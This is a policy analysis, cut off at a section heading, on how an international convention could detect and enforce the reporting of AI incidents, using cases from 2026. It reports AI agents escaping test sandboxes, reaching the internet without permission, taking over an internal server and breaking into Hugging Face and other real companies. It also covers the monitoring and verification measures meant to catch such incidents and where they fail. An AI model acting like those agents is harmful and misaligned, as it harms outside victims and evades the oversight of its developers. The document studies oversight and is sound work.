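OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack, on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had detected the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They worked out how the attackers had got in, which credentials had been taken, and that the attackers were autonomous agents, but they did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them.

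OpenAI held the missing evidence but had not recognised it. OpenAI later published a technical report with these dates:

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cybersecurity test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and shut it down |
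| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a new flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
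| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

On 17 July OpenAI was still asking whether it might be one of the victims. The alert two days later came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the Hugging Face attack. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already revoked some, as Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' account at the outside service.

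Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. A government that relied on the developer's monitoring would therefore have received no warning in June, when there was still time to prevent the attack.

Hugging Face had proof of an attack, but OpenAI had the proof of who did it. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, particularly as Hugging Face had called in the police and outside forensic specialists, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by staying silent after 20 July. Most victims lack Hugging Face's tools and staff, so a company that stayed silent would usually face a smaller risk.

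A convention could make this kind of matching routine. An affected state would send other parties the traces of an intrusion, such as server names, account names and coded versions of the stolen credentials. Each state with frontier developers would have them search their logs, and would have to reply within a fixed time. WHO's requests to governments about unreported outbreaks work in a similar way. If a state falsely denied a match and the truth came out later, it would clearly be in breach of the convention.

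Developers would object that a hostile government could use such requests to learn what their agents were doing. Drafters could reduce this risk by allowing requests only about traces from an actual intrusion and limiting replies to "match" or "no match". But no one can make a request until a victim has noticed something.

### The Gemini break-ins

Google's case shows that an incident can stay out of public view even when several organisations know about it. In May 2026 its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular, the firm that had also supplied Anthropic's test environments. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini was meant to attack a fictional company with the same name as a real one. It got into one real system by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it found in a public repository.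 Google said the model stopped each time it realised that the target was real.

Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google contacted the three companies but made no public announcement until 18 September, when it confirmed the break-ins after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google did not think disclosure was necessary because the model did no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives a slightly different reason, that Google's safety checks had worked as intended.

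The victims knew, and a Google spokesperson said that the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. It would therefore be unfair to call this a cover-up, although the article does not identify the authorities. Neither Sabin nor The Irish Times names the three companies or their countries, so outsiders can't tell whether another state should have been warned. If one should have been warned, and Google's home state said nothing, the other parties to a convention would have had no public evidence of the incident for about seven weeks after Google learned of it.

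Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by 7 August Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all disclosed break-ins during tests with Irregular. These disclosures gave reporters a reason to ask about Google. If a developer had run its tests alone, reporters would have had fewer people to ask.

### What victims can see

Victims' logs are the best evidence of an attack on an outside system, but they only help if the victim reads them. At least two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not notice, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that none of the three did.

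Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's agent in its Medicare portal. Of the four victims whose response is known, only Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate.

Some intrusions are hard to see even in good logs. An agent that uses a real employee's password leaves records much like the employee's own. OpenAI's agents also worked through a customer's program on Modal, a cloud service, and through public websites, so some of the traffic that reached Hugging Face would have seemed to come from unrelated companies. A victim that finds the break-in may still blame a criminal group.

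### What cloud and chip records show

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several ways to track the computing power used for AI. Chip makers and sellers could report each transfer of advanced chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could check each customer's identity and report how much computing power they use. Governments could look for undeclared data centres using satellite and infrared images, electricity records and customs data.

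All of this would show where the chips are and how heavily they are used, but not what a model did with an internet connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an ordinary series of tests, and a report of total chip use would probably have looked normal.

A cloud company's traffic records are more useful to investigators who already suspect an incident. But some developers, including Google, run their models in their own data centres, so the developer keeps the traffic records itself and they are no more independent than its logs.

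### What evaluators and auditors can see

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and sometimes investigate accidents. An evaluator embedded in a company, with permanent access to its logs, could find incidents that have no victim and that staff have overlooked. How much it finds depends on its terms of access. OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

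Evaluators can also help cause incidents. Irregular's test set-up had given the models internet access by mistake, so the firm had its own reputation to protect when it learned of the break-ins. It still told the developers, which are also its customers. A convention could require evaluators to notify the competent authority when they tell the developer.

Government testers have less reason to protect a developer. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The British government therefore had first-hand knowledge of an incident with an American model. However, the institute sees only its own tests, and Scholefield and colleagues note that such institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on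 models developed in their own country. Other states would then depend on the home state's institute.

Auditors, who periodically check whether a company follows its rules, can examine whether its logs are complete and whether the incidents in them match the reports it sent. They will find little by reading a random sample, because incidents are so rare. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs from Anthropic's July review would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six that led to break-ins, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for a 50% chance.

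Automated searches can cover every run, but they may also miss incidents. Anthropic's July review used the full set of test records, yet the company reported a fourth hacking incident afterward. ETV Bharat notes that this report followed a researcher's resignation over safety concerns, without claiming that the resignation caused it.

### What people inside and outside the company can reveal

Whistleblowers can expose incidents that leave no outside trace, such as a theft of weights or a model that evaded its controls, and can explain what log entries mean. Their value depends on how many people know about an incident and whether any of them will take the risk of reporting it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not protect reports to foreign governments. An American engineer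 who told a Chinese official about a hidden incident could face prosecution, and a Chinese engineer who told an American official would probably face worse. A convention could let staff report to an international office instead, though their home state might still treat that as disloyal.

Journalists are good at uncovering secrets that many people know and nobody has a duty to publish, as in the Gemini story. But they cannot demand logs, and their reports usually come too late to serve as an early warning. They also work much more freely in some countries than in others. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the press would probably expose more American failures to report incidents than Chinese ones, and American negotiators might reasonably count that as a disadvantage.

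Intelligence services can look almost anywhere, including inside a developer's network, without the other party's consent. But a government that learns of an incident by spying may keep quiet to protect its source, or because it hopes to exploit what it has found. If it does make an accusation, other states have little way to check it. Smaller countries mostly lack this capability and would have to rely on what an ally chose to share.

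### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Several researchers have worked out how states could check one another's promises about AI. The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It describes six "layers" of verification, three using hardware and three relying on people, that could each detect violations without the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers similar material but discusses physical inspection more.

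| Method | What it checks | Who gains access | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Whether each chip's recorded activity matches what the developer declared | A verifier, through confidential analysis | Some versions common now; treaty use needs more research | Models and data, if the protection fails |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Both sides vet the devices | Not yet; one version might take under two years to design and test | Models and data, if someone tampers with a device |
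| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-running of the work | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing used | A secure computing centre that both sides trust | Not yet | Code and data sent for re-running |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips there are and whether they stay in place | Foreign inspectors, with cameras | Could start now | Size and layout of sites |
| Random electronic challenges to chips | Whether a chip is busy when it should be idle | An auditor | At the proposal stage | Very little, since the auditor does not see the work |
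| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know | A designated office | Could start now | Whatever staff disclose |
| Interviews with staff | Whether different people's accounts agree | Inspectors | Could start with little preparation | Depends on the questions |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can collect | The agency | In use | Potentially everything |

The challenges to chips come from Belfield, who draws on earlier work. The remaining methods come from the other two plans.

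The methods that are ready now all require people to talk or foreigners to enter buildings. Baker and colleagues think the people-based layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but they can't say how effective these would be against a state that tries to hide a violation. They expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they studied need years of work, but argue that physical access can often substitute for the technology if governments have enough political will.

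Governments probably would not accept so much access just to enforce a notification duty. They might accept inspectors to prevent an arms race or a catastrophe, but warnings about break-ins and near misses are worth less to them. Challenge inspections would be less of a burden because they happen only when one state accuses another and demands an inspection. Scholefield and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but no state requested a challenge inspection in that convention's first 25 years, even though members accused one another of violations.

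### Why hidden incidents are harder to check than training limits

Most of these plans aim to enforce limits on training powerful models. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A secret project of that size needs buildings, electricity and equipment. Inspectors can look for one by counting the chips, verifying how much computing the declared projects used, and checking whether enough remains for a forbidden project.

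This method fails for incidents because an incident can happen within declared work and use almost no computing power. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during authorised tests, on authorised machines. An inspector could have accounted for every chip and still missed all three break-ins. To rule out a hidden incident, someone would have to check what every copy of every model did.

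Scher and Thiergart call this wider task monitoring inference, where inference means the use of a model after training. They consider it difficult because the verifier has to know about all such use and monitor it. One suggestion is to keep the model's weights in a secure data centre and watch that centre closely. Another is for an AI system trusted by both sides to examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. That depends on favourable advances in AI, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the system.

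A notification convention could adopt a smaller version of this. Developers would keep tamper-resistant logs for agents that can reach the internet, or that could if a test environment failed. An approved program would search the logs for signs of unauthorised access and give the home state's competent authority the date and type of any match. Foreign governments would receive proof that the search had taken place and that nobody had altered the logs beforehand, without seeing the logs themselves. Chip accounting could support this by showing that the developer was not running agents without logs on other machines.

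The logs would contain trade secrets and, for public products, people's private conversations. Starting with internal tests and research agents would be sensible, because they caused most of the known break-ins in 2026 and involve fewer customers. A search program would also miss new kinds of incident, and people would have to investigate its matches because some would be false alarms.

A state could also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in its own right, just as a home state could treat a developer's missing logs as a violation. This is probably the most practical way to verify compliance with a notification duty.

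### An illustration of detection probability

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model breaks into a foreign company and its home state says nothing. There is a 0.10 chance that the victim notices and traces the attack to the developer, a 0.10 chance that an employee reveals it, and a 0.05 chance that a foreign intelligence service discovers it and tells others. If these chances are independent, so that the failure of one channel does not affect the others, the incident stays hidden only when all three fail:

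Detection probability = 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.23

The home state's failure to report would go undetected with a probability of about 0.77. If it hid three such incidents, and these were also independent of one another, the chance that at least one became known would rise to 1 − 0.77³, or about 0.54.

Channels often depend on the same thing. For example, the victim may be able to trace the attack only with information from an employee, so the two channels succeed or fail together and detect no more than one would. If the intelligence service also depends on that employee, the whole system detects no more than its best channel would alone. An incident with no outside victim removes the victim channel completely, and the company may limit knowledge of the incident to a few trusted staff.

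| Situation | Calculation | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent channels | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Victim and employee succeed or fail together | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.145 |
| All three depend on the same employee | Highest single chance | 0.10 |
| Incident inside the company, with no outside victim | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.145 |
| The same, with few staff aware and a 0.02 chance that one speaks | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 | 0.07 |

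The real cases of 2026 were linked, which made discovery more likely. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI to recognise its own role, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same. Irregular also warned several developers about the same fault. A government that hides one incident therefore has to consider what others might reveal about similar incidents elsewhere. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, however, several of the later discoveries might never have happened.

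These probabilities also set no time limit on discovery. The Gemini break-ins count as detected even though the public learned of them four months later, when a warning would have had little value. The chance of discovery within a week would be lower in every row of the table.

One good channel would help more than several weak ones. Four more independent channels, each with a 0.10 chance of detecting the incident, would raise the first figure from 0.23 to about 0.50. A single embedded evaluator who found half of all incidents would raise it to 0.62. For the incident that only a few staff know about, the same evaluator would raise the figure from 0.07 to 0.53, provided that the evaluator could tell the competent authority without needing the developer's permission.

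## Whether reciprocity and reputation can make states report

A government that discovers a serious AI incident before anyone else has to decide whether to tell other countries. Even without penalties, it has two reasons to tell them. One is reciprocity, in which each party reports because it expects the others to, and may stop if they stop. The other is reputational damage, meaning what a party loses in later dealings because others know it hid something.

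### The choice between reporting and hiding

Reporting an incident has a cost, c. It includes blame, lost business and any secrets the report gives away, and it depends partly on how other countries react, as South Africa learned from the Omicron travel bans. Hiding the incident costs nothing unless the other parties find out. The chance that they do is the detection probability, p. If they find out, the state suffers a loss of trust and standing, L. It also loses V, the value of the warnings that they would otherwise have sent it in future. A state that weighs only these costs reports when:

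p(L + V) ≥ c

V can determine whether a state reports. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10, L is 30 and p is 0.23, the earlier figure for three independent channels of detection. If the other parties would keep sending warnings regardless, the expected loss from hiding the incident is 0.23 × 30, or 6.9. That is less than 10, so the state hides it. If the state would also lose future warnings worth 25, the expected loss rises to 0.23 × 55, or about 12.7, and the state reports.

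| Situation | p | Expected cost of hiding, without V | Expected cost of hiding, with V | Decision if reporting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent channels | 0.23 | 6.9 | 12.7 | Reports only if it would lose warnings |
| Victim and employee succeed or fail together | 0.145 | 4.4 | 8.0 | Hides |
| Incident inside the company, with few staff aware | 0.07 | 2.1 | 3.9 | Hides |
| The same, with an embedded evaluator | 0.53 | 15.9 | 29.2 | Reports |

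Future warnings change the decision only in the first row. L and V would have to total about 143 before the state reported the incident that only a few staff know about. Improving detection would be more realistic than making the loss of trust that large.

The calculation favors reporting only if exposure harms a government more than an honest report would. L therefore has to include the blame the government was trying to avoid, plus a further penalty for the concealment. If other states ignored the concealment and kept sending warnings, L would be no larger than c and V would be zero, so hiding would be the better choice for the government whenever p was below 1.

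V also depends on how patient the government is. Suppose the warnings are worth 6.25 a year, starting next year. If the government values each year at 80% of the one before, they are worth 25 in total. A government that may soon lose an election might value each year at only half of the one before, so the same warnings would be worth 6.25 in total. The expected loss from hiding the incident then falls to 8.3, and the government hides it.

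In practice nobody knows p, and ministers who have kept secrets successfully may guess it too low. The person deciding may also have different interests from the country, since a minister who would lose office over a report has a strong personal reason to conceal the incident. Other omissions make reporting look worse than it is. An incident that is still spreading may hurt the home state too, and reporting could bring foreign help in containing it. A cautious government might also report at a lower p, because it fears a scandal more than the average loss suggests.

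### How far a bad reputation spreads

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a book on how states cooperate without a world government, helped make reputation central to theories of compliance. Keohane argues that selfish governments may follow inconvenient rules because they fear retaliation, worry about setting precedents and want to protect their reputations (quoted in Downs and Jones, *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, 2002).

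Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, developed the idea further in *Reputation and International Law* (2008), which argues that a reputation for compliance is valuable because it lets a state make promises that others believe. Thompson's review of Guzman's book *How International Law Works* describes three mechanisms: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. None requires states to care about law for its own sake. But according to a reviewer in Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), Guzman concedes that reciprocity and retaliation are not very effective in treaties with many parties. A worldwide AI convention would therefore have to rely mostly on reputation, while an agreement between the United States and China could use all three.

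Reputation and reciprocity depend on information about who has complied. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, observes that many theorists expect international institutions to provide this information but have made little effort to specify how. If an incident stays hidden, the state that failed to report it loses no trust, however much its partners value honesty.

Downs and Jones doubt that a state has a single reputation. States often keep some treaties well and others badly, and their partners notice the difference. A breach should reduce trust only in agreements that face similar pressures and that the offending state values no more than the one it broke. Downs and Jones compare this to hiring a neighbour's teenage son who has long been reliable at odd jobs but turns out to be hopeless at building a website. The employer should stop giving him programming work but can still trust him to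 look after the house.

If they are right, a state that hid an AI incident would lose trust mainly in other agreements on AI and perhaps on cybersecurity. Its trading partners would have little reason to expect it to break a tariff agreement. Suppose this halves L in the illustration, from 30 to 15. The expected loss from hiding the incident becomes 0.23 × 40, or 9.2, and the state hides it even though it risks losing future warnings.

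Governments sometimes punish a breach in one field by withholding cooperation in another. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. Downs and Jones regard this as coercion, because the United States did not infer from that record that China would cheat on trade. They add that such links are rare and selective, so a government deciding whether to hide an incident could not be sure of facing one.

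Reputation also protects some victims better than others. Downs and Jones expect states to be more careful about promises to large, valued partners, at least where they can give a treaty's benefits to some members but not others. Warnings are such a benefit, because a home state can tell Washington or Beijing about an incident without telling a small country that has little to offer in return.

A state can even build a good record in order to deceive. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player earns trust when little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes are high. A state could report a dozen minor break-ins and then hide the theft of a dangerous model. Its partners should therefore not treat many reports of minor incidents as proof that it would report a major one.

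Fear of a bad reputation can still deter a government that overestimates the damage. In one set of surveys, South Koreans believed that if their country broke a commitment in one field, Americans would be pessimistic about its compliance in others. The Americans were more optimistic than the South Koreans expected. But officials who deal with foreign governments every day may judge the damage more accurately than the public.

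### Incapacity and shallow promises

A government may also fail to report without having weighed the consequences. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take time.

Their most relevant evidence concerns a reporting duty. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, requires members to report each year how much they consume of certain ozone-destroying chemicals. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully complied. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise, and the members set up a group of experts to deal with the problem. Threatening these countries with a loss of trust would not have given them the missing data.

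Rich countries can also lack the capacity to comply, particularly when a treaty depends on what companies do. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq obtained supplies for its secret nuclear weapons programme from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls. Governments would face the same difficulty with developers under an AI convention. But capacity does not explain every failure. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European air pollution agreement, parties with more political capacity did not comply better.

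Chayes and Chayes also think that officials tend to follow an established rule because reconsidering it every time would waste effort. An official who proposes an outright breach has to persuade colleagues who are used to complying. This could help an AI convention if the people who handle incidents send notices as part of their ordinary work, but much less if every notice needs a minister's approval.

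Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that it proves much. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging two school orchestras by their number of mistakes, without asking which one played the harder music. States mostly choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the required change the "depth" of cooperation.

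They illustrate this with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% holds if each country would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even a threat to punish forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the principle applies to incident reports. A government gives up little by reporting a contained break-in but a great deal by reporting the theft of a military model's weights, so getting it to report the theft takes a stronger threat.

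Strong threats are also hard to believe. Downs and Jones point out that once a permanent punishment hurts both sides, the offender can propose a fresh start and the others gain by accepting. V should therefore cover only the warnings that a state would miss during a realistic suspension. If the warnings are worth 6.25 a year, as above, and the patient government would lose them for only one year, V is 5. The expected loss from hiding is then about 8, too little to make the government report. The suspension would have to last four years for reporting to be the better choice.

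Both sides of this debate are probably right about different incidents. Training and clear forms should help with minor incidents that a government has no strong reason to hide, but they will do little for the few it badly wants to keep secret.

### Agreements between the United States and Russia

Washington and Moscow have exchanged safety notices for more than fifty years, even when they trusted each other very little. Dai cites evidence from Downs and colleagues that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some of their arms control agreements, whose texts contained no formal enforcement. Three of the two countries' bilateral arrangements, and one multilateral arrangement, come close to a notification duty. Most of the details below come from *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026).

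| Arrangement | What the parties exchange | How often | When relations soured | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of unexplained nuclear incidents and interference with missile warning systems; advance notice of some launches towards the other party | After an incident, or before a launch it covers | Outlasted the Cold War, but with little public evidence on accident notices | No end date |
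| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Warnings of dangerous activities at sea, three to five days ahead; signals between ships; information about incidents | Whenever needed, with a yearly review | Reviews took place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014 | In force; renews every three years |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Planned date, launch area and impact area of long-range missiles, at least 24 hours ahead | Before every launch it covers | No reported disruptions | In force |
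| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 (many members) | Notice of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets; yearly declarations | Before every launch, and once a year | Russia stopped sending notices in 2008 | Still operating, but members keep the exchanges confidential |

The 1988 agreement has the best record. It covers intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, whereas earlier agreements covered only some of these launches (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, 1988). Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, but said it was still sending launch notices. In 2024 it notified the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

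Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, a Russian analyst treated the launch notifications as part of New START and urged both governments to continue them. But the 1988 agreement on these notifications is separate, and the State Department said in 2025 that it would remain in force after New START expired. Alberque and colleagues infer continued compliance from the fact that neither side has accused the other of a breach. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because the two governments keep most of the details confidential.

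Trust explains little of this success. Each side has satellites that detect missile launches, so p is close to 1. A notice reveals little that the other side would not soon see, so c is small. The sender also benefits, because a notice reduces the risk that someone will mistake its test for an attack. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American missiles. This is shallow cooperation by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because each side has a good reason to send notices even without an agreement.

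The Incidents at Sea agreement benefits both navies in a similar way, since each has ships and crews at risk. It followed years of dangerous manoeuvres. In 1968, for example, a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low over an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The navies negotiated the agreement and run it themselves, which Alberque and colleagues think may have protected it from politics. The missed reviews were ten years apart, which Alberque and colleagues call a bizarre coincidence. But Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so politics may well explain at least the review missed that year.

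Under the Hague Code, reciprocity has given states reasons both to stop reporting and to start. Russia began sending launch notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States had been waiting for a more ambitious bilateral system, which never came into operation. It began sending notices under the Code in June 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Outsiders can't tell whether this worked, since the members keep the notices confidential. Alberque and colleagues give the number of members as 145 in one place and 154 in another.

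The more ambitious system included a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian staff would have shared data from their warning systems around the clock. The two governments agreed to build it in 2000, but disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes stopped the project. They kept the much simpler 1988 agreement. An AI convention that began with a joint monitoring centre could easily stall for similar reasons.

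### Why accident reports are a harder test

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) is the closest of the four to an AI notification duty, because it requires immediate notice of accidents. It has no end date and obliges the parties to consult on questions that arise. But it offers little evidence of how a government behaves when it has something to hide. In October 1986 an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, informed President Ronald Reagan the next day. It is unclear whether Moscow was acting under the agreement. There was also little chance of keeping the accident secret, because the submarine had surfaced in waters that American forces patrolled.

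India and Pakistan provide a more worrying example, because three decades of routine information exchanges did not lead India to report an embarrassing accident promptly. The two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several military crises. In 2005 they also agreed to give at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, though each has complained that the other missed some. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before crashing. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. This did not breach the 2005 agreement, which did not cover cruise missiles.

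Regular launches give both sides practice, and a missing notice stands out immediately. Accidents give them much less evidence of each other's honesty. Suppose two states each have 20 launches to announce a year and one serious AI incident every two years. Over ten years, each will have 200 launches and five incidents. If one state failed to announce half its launches, the other would see about 100 obvious gaps. If it hid half its AI incidents and p was 0.23, the other would discover an average of 0.6 of them.

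Minor AI incidents may be frequent enough to give states some practice at reporting. Within a few months in 2026, several companies disclosed break-ins by their models, so a duty to send short notices of such events could keep the contact points in regular use. Regular test messages would also show whether anyone was reading them. But a government that had sent dozens of short notices might still hide a serious incident, as India's conduct in 2022 suggests.

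### Why withholding a warning is a poor punishment

Under strict reciprocity, a state could respond to another state's hiding an incident by withholding its own next warning. That would hurt hospitals, banks and others in the offending country, most of which had no part in the concealment. It could also hurt the state that withheld the warning, because stolen model weights or a malicious software package can spread from one country to another.

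The threat to withhold warnings in return would often be too slow or too subtle to work. The punishing state might have nothing to report for a year. When it did withhold a warning, the offender might never notice, and so would have no reason to change its behaviour. If the punishing state announced what it was doing, it would be admitting its own breach of the convention. If the convention had many parties, the punishing state would also have to warn everyone except the offender and rely on them not to pass the warning on.

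Brazil and Norway are not home to a leading frontier developer, so they might receive many warnings but would have very few to withhold. The United States, which has several such developers, would send more warnings than it received, so V would be small for the state whose reports matter most. If V were only 5 in the illustration, the expected loss from hiding an incident would again be about 8, and the United States would stay silent unless it cared more about its reputation.

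Making other benefits depend on compliance would be safer. The parties could reserve detailed technical analysis, joint exercises and access to one another's experts for states that report, while still warning everyone about immediate danger. This would raise V for a state with many developers of its own, since it might value foreign analysis even if it seldom needed foreign warnings. It would do little to persuade a government that already had better experts than everyone else.

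### What developers gain and lose

A developer deciding whether to tell its home state faces a similar choice, but it risks lost customers, a lower share price and trouble with regulators. It also benefits little from future warnings to governments unless those governments pass on what they learn.

Customers are a weak check because they can see only the incidents that companies disclose. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents, and may look more dangerous than a rival that never searched. Large customers could correct for this by asking how a company monitors its agents as well as how many incidents it has reported.

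*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and others later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for withheld ones. Part of the difference may be a penalty for concealment, but companies also seemed to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have reduced share values more even if disclosed. The study estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already saw about a 40% chance that one had happened. If AI developers behave similarly, few will voluntarily report an incident that nobody suspects.

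An incident can become harder to keep secret when a company changes owners or managers. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 and told neither the public nor the people affected. A new chief executive disclosed the theft a year later. New owners and managers have less reason to keep an incident secret than the people who first concealed it. Employees who move to a rival may also have less reason to stay quiet, though confidentiality agreements can prevent them from speaking.

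Regulators can make disclosure safer by explaining in advance how they will treat it. The US Department of Justice does this for companies that report their own misconduct, so that they can predict the outcome. But company lawyers sometimes conclude that it is still rational to say nothing, according to Radical Compliance's *DOJ Plugs Cooperation, Compliance*. A regulator's goodwill gives a company little reason to report misconduct if it does not expect anyone to find out.

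Aviation has had more success by reducing the risk to people who report. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, but had reported it only within their own company. The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. NASA removes the names, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. It has received more than two million reports since then.

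Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes, and made it an offence not to. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many probably concerned minor events, but the controllers had evidently known about far more problems than they had been reporting. Because Denmark introduced the protection and the duty together, it's unclear how much each contributed.

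An AI scheme could copy the protection for honest reports and use an office separate from the regulator. Anonymity would be much harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, and a useful description of an incident would often reveal whose model was involved. Pilots also risk their own lives if a fault goes uncorrected, whereas a developer may see a warning mainly as help for its competitors.

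## What can be done when a state or a developer stays silent

A government has no strong reason to report an incident it could hide if it expects that staying silent would lose it little trust and few future warnings. Other parties can try to create one by penalising silence. Their options against a state range from a private complaint to United Nations sanctions, and the harsher ones tend to take years. The United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, can block or avoid nearly all of them. Governments can penalise developers more easily, but they have barely begun to do so.

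| Measure against a state | Who decides | What the accuser must show | Time taken in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The states concerned | Nothing | About six months (Cuba and the United States, 1997) |
| Public finding | A meeting of the parties, on a committee's advice | A missed deadline or limit | Weeks (late ozone data, 2025) |
| Loss of treaty benefits | A meeting of the parties | A breach that continues after warnings | Five years (North Korea, 2020–2025) |
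| Countermeasures | The injured state alone | A breach of a duty owed to it | Ten weeks to an agreement to arbitrate (United States and France, 1978) |
| Court ruling | Judges or arbitrators whom both sides have accepted | The breach, with evidence | Almost two years (Britain and Albania, 1947–1949) |
| Security Council sanctions | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | A threat to peace, as the council judges it | Over four years (Iran, 2002–2006) |

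### Consultation and public findings

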